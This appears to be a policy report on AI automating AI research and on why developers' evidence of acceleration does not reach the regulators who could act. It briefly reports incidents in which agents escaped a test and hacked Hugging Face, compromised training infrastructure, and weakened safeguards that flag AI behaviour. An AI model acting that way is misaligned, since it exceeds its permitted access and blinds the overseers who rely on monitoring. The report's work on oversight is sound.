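# The split between those who can see AI research speeding up and those with the authority to respond

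## The problem and its parts

AI companies now use their own AI systems to do part of the research that produces better ones. How much this speeds up the research matters to governments as well as the companies, but the companies hold most of the evidence. On 27 November 2026, a committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, for the unredacted text of an outside assessment of the speed-up in its research. Anthropic refused a week later. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the redacted material commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify" the assessors' work.

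### How AI speeds up AI research

Building a leading AI model takes both engineering and research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports the findings of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists typical tasks for each. Engineers write the code for an experiment, watch for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas should get some of the company's computing power. AI research automation means using AI systems for any of this work.

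Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two cases of Claude doing AI engineering and research. In the first, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting at fault, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. In the second, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

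A better model can do more of this work, which in turn produces a better model. In its *Technical primer*, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the full automation of that loop, when no human needs to intervene. In an older usage, the term meant a program that rewrites its own running code. The current usage requires only that each generation of models do the work of building the next, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

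Experts disagree about what will happen as AI automates more of AI research. Toner and colleagues describe several possibilities. The gains may compound, with each one automating more of the remaining work, until progress is hundreds of times faster than people alone could achieve. The speedup may instead die out because each further improvement takes more effort than the last one saved. Or people may keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so that research moves quickly but still needs them.

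Bottlenecks may also limit the speedup, as described by Amdahl's law in computer science. If AI takes over 80% of the work and does it ten times as fast, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times as fast, because the other 20% still takes as long as before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole job would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has met a mild form of this problem: once Claude was writing much of the code, human review became the new bottleneck. Computing power may be another bottleneck, since experiments need chips as well as ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues, however, that once AI can do all of the research, better software alone could plausibly keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware.

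Bottlenecks also mean that a modest rise in overall speed can hide a large change in how the work gets done. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and that carried out the assessment the committee wanted, found Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from that figure. (Cotra is at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text.)

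The calculation treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency gains that researchers find, so the two growth rates add. If only the efficiency gains speed up, they must come more than twice as fast to double the overall growth rate, and three times as fast if they supplied half of earlier progress. Cotra settles on two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and about AI's share in it. Finding efficiency gains takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output rises with the square root of each, then getting two to three times the output from the same experimental computing power takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty. The result depends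 heavily on the equal weighting. If labour has 70% of the weight instead, the four-to-nine range falls to about three to five.

The institutions that have to respond do not speed up along with the research. If research moves twice as fast as before, a rule that takes two years to write arrives after four years' worth of progress at the old pace. The AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. Toner and colleagues add that automation reduces oversight from within, because researchers have less time to review work they already find hard to follow. Automation may also widen the gap between the models the public can use and those in internal deployment, meaning use inside the company whether or not they are ever released. In the extreme case, research accelerates enormously in secret,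 and outsiders notice only when its products begin to act in the world.

Other cases are possible even if research becomes fully automatic. A system that excels at AI research might still need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. That delay would give governments some time to respond, provided they knew that AI research had been automated.

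### Evidence, expertise, incentive and power

To respond, an actor needs evidence, the expertise to interpret it, an incentive to act, and the legal power to do so. Acceleration evidence is any data bearing on whether, and by how much, AI is speeding up AI progress. Those who have this evidence may still be unsure what it means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the non-public evidence its assessors saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. A developer and an outsider may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the company's view that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR also thought it plausible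 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

More data may not end such disagreements. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away results that don't fit their view. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one camp infers a deep limit, while the other blames poor software tools and expects the problem to disappear. Expertise here is partly a matter of judgement, so a government that hires good experts may still get conflicting answers.

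Expertise and legal power can also belong to different institutions. The AI Security Institute has three years' experience of testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to "mandate requirements for frontier developers". A legislature can change the law but has few people who could interpret a developer's internal measurements.

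A developer has little incentive to slow down alone, because it would bear all the losses and might only let a rival take the lead. Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects.

Roughly, the four attributes fell out as follows at the end of 2026.

| Actor | Evidence | Expertise | Incentive to act | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
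| Developers (management) | Most of it | High, though they disagree on what it means | Weak while rivals carry on | Over their own research, not over rivals' |
| Developers' employees | Parts, depending on their job | High | Mixed: personal concern against career and pay | None, and limited protection if they speak out |
| Outside assessors | What the developer agrees to show | High | Strong on informing the public, but they need continued access | None |
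| Regulators and government institutes | Public data, voluntary disclosures, some model tests | Uneven | A public duty, weighed against growth and rivalry between countries | Varies widely; the UK institute imposes no requirements |
| Legislatures | Published documents, testimony, whatever companies send | Little of their own | A duty to constituents | Can make law, slowly |

No row is strong in every column. Employees come closest to having both knowledge and a reason to use it, but most whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal conduct, as Toner and colleagues point out, and a worrying acceleration may not break any law.

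### Three ways a response can fail

Evidence inside a company can fail in three ways to prompt a response from the authorities outside it, and each needs a different fix.

Those with the authority to respond may never receive the information. When Anthropic refused the committee's request, the chair replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. The chair argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but no reason to keep it from Parliament (Byrne, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had also declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. Legislators are sometimes unsure what companies must tell the government. After OpenAI's agents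 escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the chair of another Commons committee asked the minister for AI which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The evidence may also arrive distorted without the authority knowing. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers of the public version at least know that something is missing. An authority gets no such warning with a self-report, meaning information that it gets from the company it oversees and cannot check. Toner and colleagues give reasons to expect slanted reports: companies may not bother to collect an awkward measurement, may withhold it as a trade secret, or may share what suits the story they are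 telling investors.

Officials can be misled about the pace of AI research even when nobody lies to them. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and added that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An official who received this accurate figure without the caveat would overestimate the gain.

Finally, those with authority may receive sound evidence and not act. They may lack the power, doubt the interpretation, or judge that the downsides of acting are too great. Informed people disagree about whether acceleration will continue, so an official who prefers to wait can usually find a respected expert who agrees. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a parliamentary question and answer, opposition MP David Reed asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed with Washington the idea of giving the US government power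 to temporarily halt advanced AI development. The minister, Chris Elmore, described regular contact with the Americans and close monitoring of frontier models, but did not say whether the idea had come up. METR's assessment was only four weeks old, so it would be harsh to call that inaction, though inaction also looks like monitoring in its early stages.

A right to demand documents would address the problem of evidence never reaching the authority. It would help less when the evidence is distorted, because the authority also needs a way to check what it receives. It would not help when the authority already knows what is happening but hesitates to act. Regulators have faced these difficulties before, when the US aviation authority relied on Boeing's employees and bank supervisors relied on banks' own risk models.

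### The claim to test

The claim is that developers have evidence that AI research is speeding up but no incentive to act on it, while regulators have the authority to act but lack the evidence. Much of this is true, but both parts are inaccurate as stated.

Developers do sometimes act on what they see. After the Hugging Face incident, according to Turing Post, OpenAI paused one kind of training on models intended for release while it secured the environments in which that training ran. Reed's question refers to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. Anthropic has also written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and White's letter mentions a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But OpenAI was responding to a security breach, not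 to evidence of acceleration. A company that delays a release can keep using the model for research, and Anthropic's offer depends on a means of verification that does not yet exist. Developers therefore have some incentive to act, but it depends on conditions largely outside any one company's control.

Regulators can see some of this progress. Elmore told Parliament that the AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment, though Ruberry's report shows that a company can decline. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its public index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Outsiders could see from these scores that progress had quickened, but not how much of the change came from AI doing the research. Epoch AI points to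 the rise, at about the same time, of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders lack this kind of information and proposes regular public figures on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes.

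It is also not fully settled who has the authority to respond. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). In January, Toner and colleagues judged that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's transparency law did little to reveal how far AI research had been automated, and that the EU's AI Act might not cover models a company uses only internally and outside Europe. In the United States, an advocacy group's plan to make developers tell the US government how they use AI to build new models was still a proposal in October (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

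## What developers can see that outsiders cannot

Outsiders have no direct way to measure AI research automation. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that evidence about it depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published much more since then. But each company chooses what to count, and many of the published figures record how much staff use AI or how useful they find it, rather than how much it speeds up research, which is harder to measure.

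### Types of internal evidence

A developer knows how well a model performs before the public does, and often uses it for research in the meantime. Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. But Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well a model chooses what to work on.

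Anthropic has tried to test that kind of judgement too. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the results show improvement between models, but not that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

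Outsiders see scores like these when a company decides to publish them. They can also run their own tests on released models, but the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Developers also know how much computing power each project uses and how many experiments they get from it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so some of the rise may be due to more chips.

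Records of computing power can also show whether a restriction has slowed research. In August, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, and the total hardly changed. An outsider who knew only about the restriction might have assumed that research had slowed. Outsiders rarely get such detail. Anthropic's published split between AI development and safety research covered a single week in July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

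Logs of what AI agents do are the most detailed evidence. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. But an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Spending can also rise without more useful work being done. The median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the recent growth may come from staff switching to more expensive models.

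Developers can learn more from the content of the logs than from their volume. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research and found that high-level planning still made up a tiny fraction. It also noticed fewer posts in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. These are small signs, but the researchers weren't acting this way to impress anyone. Outsiders see only the summaries and charts that a company makes from such records.

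Companies also survey their staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This is strong evidence that researchers value the agents, although the trade was hypothetical.

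Even an accurate productivity figure would not settle how fast AI is improving. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold gain it reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from an AI safety group, guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast, so a fourfold gain would come close. The critique also doubts that the gain was really fourfold.

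### What the published figures count

The share of work that AI does with little or no help is the closest measure of automation. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a figure for it.

| Company | What it measured | Measured against | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work that Claude leads under human supervision | The company's AI research and development work, weighted by human working time | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
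| OpenAI | Tasks that agents finish with no human intervention | Tasks given to agents that would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |

Anthropic based its figure on about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, which it grouped into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader then placed the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. None of the work reached the top level, full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

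One weakness is that Claude was grading Claude's work. Another is that the 26% depends on where the line between collaborating and leading is drawn. If much of the work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of it above the line. The rise from under 1% is probably real, but it does not mean Claude became 26 times as useful in six months.

OpenAI's figure depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The success rate rises if they learn what agents are good at, even if the agents stay the same, and it can fall while agents improve if researchers hand over harder tasks. OpenAI itself warned of this. It also changed its method for the November comparison. In September, it had used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. The figure is also an average across tasks with very different success rates.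 From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% don't show that OpenAI is further along, because they measure different things. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents only a tenth of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would be finishing fewer than 5% of all such tasks. On the other hand, Anthropic counts a task as led by Claude even if a person had to step in and correct it, which would disqualify the task at OpenAI. To convert one figure into the other, we would need to know how much work each company delegates and how often people intervene, measured the same way at both.

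Google DeepMind has published a different kind of figure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete in the company's own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that these tasks are far shorter than public benchmarks suggest. The figure doesn't measure how much of the research AI does or whether progress has sped up.

Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much looser meaning than full automation. Both accounts could be true, because AI that is reliable only on fairly short tasks can still speed up research if people give it enough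 of them. But an official who had read only the interview would get a very different impression from one who had read only the task data.

The phrase "twice as fast" can cause the same confusion. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That need not contradict METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, because the two ratios could differ even for the same month. Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR was comparing the models' rate of improvement with their earlier rate.

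### What to measure, and how much is too much

A common set of definitions would remove some of these problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on AI progress and oversight. Some are simple to collect, such as the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. Others take more effort because they require recording how researchers spend their time, comparing people's work with and without AI in randomised trials, or tracing how defects got past review.

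Much of the list concerns what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing people to check more work, or widen it by producing more than they can check. The paper recommends reading several metrics together, since no single one will probably capture this. For example, if a company lets AI make more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-written work, that is more worrying than either trend alone. The paper also recommends that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

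Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share it only with auditors or key officials. They advise governments to build systems for confidential reporting, and perhaps to publish only industry-wide totals. They think the best candidates for such reporting are AI use in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert the research, the division of computing power, and capital's share of spending.

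*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that metrics like these come with no threshold for what is too high. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several, but neither has named a level at which it would limit automation. An official who learns that Claude leads 26% of the work, or 60%, therefore has no rule for deciding how to respond.

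Bodkin and colleagues propose to test people's understanding instead. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could. This test gives a clear pass or fail, but it doesn't measure speed, and a team might understand all its work and still be moving faster than anyone outside could respond to. It is also hard to set a good limit on speed before anyone has several years of consistent data, which is a reason to start collecting it now.

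### How well developers know their own position

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the best-known test of this, in 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

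AI tools have improved greatly since then, and METR's later data suggest a speedup. In an update in early 2026, it estimated that developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and so the trial was missing the tasks on which AI helped most. The slowdown of 2025 is therefore weak evidence about AI researchers today, who also know their own models unusually well and can choose suitable tasks. The gap between what the developers believed and their measured times is still a reason to distrust a staff survey, including one that reports a fourfold gain.

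Companies can also be wrong about what is happening in their own systems. OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised it. In October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The company relies on this monitoring to know what its agents are doing, so weakening it also makes the company's evidence less reliable. Anthropic's engineers missed more ordinary problems, bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai. The company estimated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

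People now see only a small part of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits he barely looks at raw code anymore and says that colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Managers therefore increasingly learn about their own company's research from AI systems that summarise, grade and monitor other AI systems. Developers still know far more than outsiders, but part of their advantage is access to records that no human has read.

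### What outsiders can infer

Public benchmark scores show strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI studied. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past scores and checked which one best predicted scores it had held back. But the timing is evidence against AI research automation as the original cause. Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, and METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete sped up that October, but Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code until early 2025. Reasoning models remain the more likely cause, and another advance of that kind could produce a similar jump in scores even if AI did no more of the research.

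Benchmarks can also lead outsiders to expect too much. Naam used public scores to extrapolate how long a task models should be able to complete 80% of the time, then compared the results with the lengths that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some gap is unsurprising because real research tasks are messier than test questions, but outsiders could not have known its size until the companies published their data.

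Commercial data are even more ambiguous. The price of a given level of performance may fall because of better research, cheaper chips or a decision to accept lower profits. Epoch AI calls the acceleration in AI companies' revenue in 2026 astonishing, but one explanation it considers is a temporary boost from coding agents that had become good enough for customers to pay for. Customers would buy such agents whether or not the agents sped up research at the company that made them.

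A company's chip purchases limit how many experiments it can run. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could use public sources to estimate how a developer divides its computing power and how many researchers it employs. If a company bought many more chips while its research staff shrank, automation would be one natural explanation. But purchases don't show how a company uses its computing power. A developer could move half its chips from serving customers to automated research without buying any more.

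## Why developers may not act on what they see

A developer can have good evidence that its research is accelerating and still decide that slowing down is not worth it. It would bear the losses from a pause itself, while most of the harm from continuing would fall on people outside the company.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, in an invented example, that a pause would cost a developer 10 in late products and lost sales, and would avoid expected harm of 100 (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). The developer would bear only 5 of that 100, through lawsuits or lost customers, for example. A developer that considers only its own interests compares 5 with 10 and carries on, although society would have gained 90 from the pause. Better evidence might not change its decision. If new data raised the estimate of expected harm to 150, and the developer still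 bore a twentieth of it, its share would be 7.5, still less than 10.

If a second developer does not pause, it will probably build the same dangerous systems a little later. If the first developer therefore avoids only 20 of the harm by stopping alone, its own share of that benefit is 1, and it still loses 10, or more if its customers switch to the rival. Society's net gain also falls, from 90 to 10.

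If both developers pause, they again avoid the full 100 in harm. But each would lose 10 by pausing and spare itself only 5, so neither wants to pause, even with no race between them. A developer that bore 15% of the harm would spare itself 15, so it would gain from the joint pause.

| Share of the harm the developer bears | Net gain from pausing with no rival | Net gain from pausing alone while a rival continues | Net gain if both pause |
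|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | −9 | −5 |
| 15% | +5 | −7 | +5 |

A developer that would bear 5% of the harm will not pause unless a law compels it or liability makes it pay for more of the harm. A developer that would bear 15% would pause if it could be sure that its rival was pausing too, so it has a good reason to want a government to stop them both. It would also have little reason to cheat. Once the rival has paused, the developer's own pause avoids the other 80 in harm, of which it would bear 12, and pausing costs it only 10. That margin of 2 is small, and the chance to win the rival's customers could outweigh it.

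The exact cost of pausing is unknown but clearly large. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October to sell shares to the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. A long pause in that research would therefore threaten the plan that investors are buying into. The founders will keep most control through a special class of share, which should help them accept a loss that ordinary shareholders would not. But Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

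A developer may also believe that pausing alone would do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a strategy called the "Race to the Top". The idea is that a careful company shows that safer practices are possible, and its rivals copy them to avoid losing recruits and customers. Amodei thinks this works better when the careful company is in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If the strategy works as described, a lone pause by the most careful developer could do more harm than good, because the others would carry on without its example. The theory is convenient for a company that is ahead, and it is hard to test because nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without Anthropic.

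### Thresholds that developers set and judge

The developers that a pause would hurt also decide whether the evidence justifies one. Frontier developers publish safety policies containing thresholds, which are capability levels at which they promise to take precautions or at least warn others. Each company writes its own thresholds, judges whether it has reached them, and can rewrite them.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, to meet the threshold Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing AI research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

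This definition is reasonably strict, because Anthropic can meet it on expectations alone and "plausibly" is a low bar for attributing a speedup to AI. But it lets the company decide which earlier period to compare with, how to measure overall progress and how firm an expectation has to be. The definition was also new. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for AI research automation among the changes to its policy since the previous report. Such revisions can improve a policy, because companies drafted the early versions before anyone had seen much automation, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is getting closer to a threshold or changing it.

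In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the speed-up in its research below a factor of 2. METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

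The public wording accurately reflected Anthropic's best guess. The company also gave the private version to an outside organisation that was free to disagree with it, which suggests it was not trying to hide the figure. But a reader of the public version could not tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97, and at 1.97 the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than the distance to the threshold. When a measurement is that close to a threshold, whoever judges it has a real choice about which side to report. Anthropic had commercial reasons to prefer the lower side, and such choices can add up to a slanted picture even if no one lies.

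In its review, METR judged that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold already. These findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning about the pace of research, and a company can cross it while its current models are still too weak or too well controlled to cause a disaster. If the warning comes late, authorities lose time to prepare. METR's agreement that the risk was low carries some weight because it had disagreed with Anthropic before. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion.

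Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. On 2 November it added a warning to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published its review and its separate assessment of the speed-up. On 9 November, in the technical document accompanying its Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

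METR's review may have pushed Anthropic to decide, or Anthropic may have been heading towards that decision anyway, as the warning of 2 November suggests. A company can also be sued if its prospectus leaves out something investors needed to know, which encourages candour. Either way, Anthropic itself judged that it had reached the threshold it had set, and outsiders learned of this from a document written for potential investors.

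OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, "High" for self-improvement. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defined High as a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Under that version, a High rating requires stronger security, chiefly to prevent theft of the model, but does not require OpenAI to slow its research. Only the next level, Critical, calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI reserved that level for fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

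So a developer can honestly report that it has crossed its threshold, do everything its policy requires, and keep speeding up its research. Better security is a sensible precaution when a stolen model could speed up the thief's research, but it does not slow OpenAI's own. Google DeepMind has two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google listed both as "not reached" for Gemini 4 Argon. Because the three companies set different thresholds, their ratings are weak evidence of which company is furthest along.

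### Developers who ask to slow down

Amodei had been calling for policy to catch up with AI since at least June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This description was much more alarming than the one in Anthropic's Risk Report a month before.

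Pacing, in Amodei's sense, does not mean halting the training of models. It means taking long enough over each advance for safety work to keep up and for outsiders to confirm that it has. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

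1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with such evaluators. It left the second and third steps to collective action. Amodei explained this partly on legal grounds, saying that some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so two developers that both wanted to slow down could not agree to do so without legal risk.

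Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other companies had responded favourably, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. However, supporting a proposal for everyone to slow down does not commit any of them to slowing down first.

Employees of these companies had made a similar request. About 1,337 people signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces it in full in *Import AI 467*. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They warned that capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow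 that acceleration". The situation they describe is close to that of the developer with 15% at stake. But they asked only for the means to slow down later, so someone who wants to keep going for now could comfortably sign.

On 30 November Amodei proposed five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic made a related promise to investors, writing in its prospectus that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without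 substantial human supervision and understanding, even once that became technically possible. That promise still allows AI to speed up research a great deal before reaching that point.

Anthropic's voluntary steps have given outsiders useful information. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the company's periodic reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed some alarming things that it did not have to. Publishing reports and letting evaluators in may embarrass a company and take up staff time, but they do little to slow its research. Holding back a finished model, as Anthropic has also done, costs more in sales but need not slow the research either.

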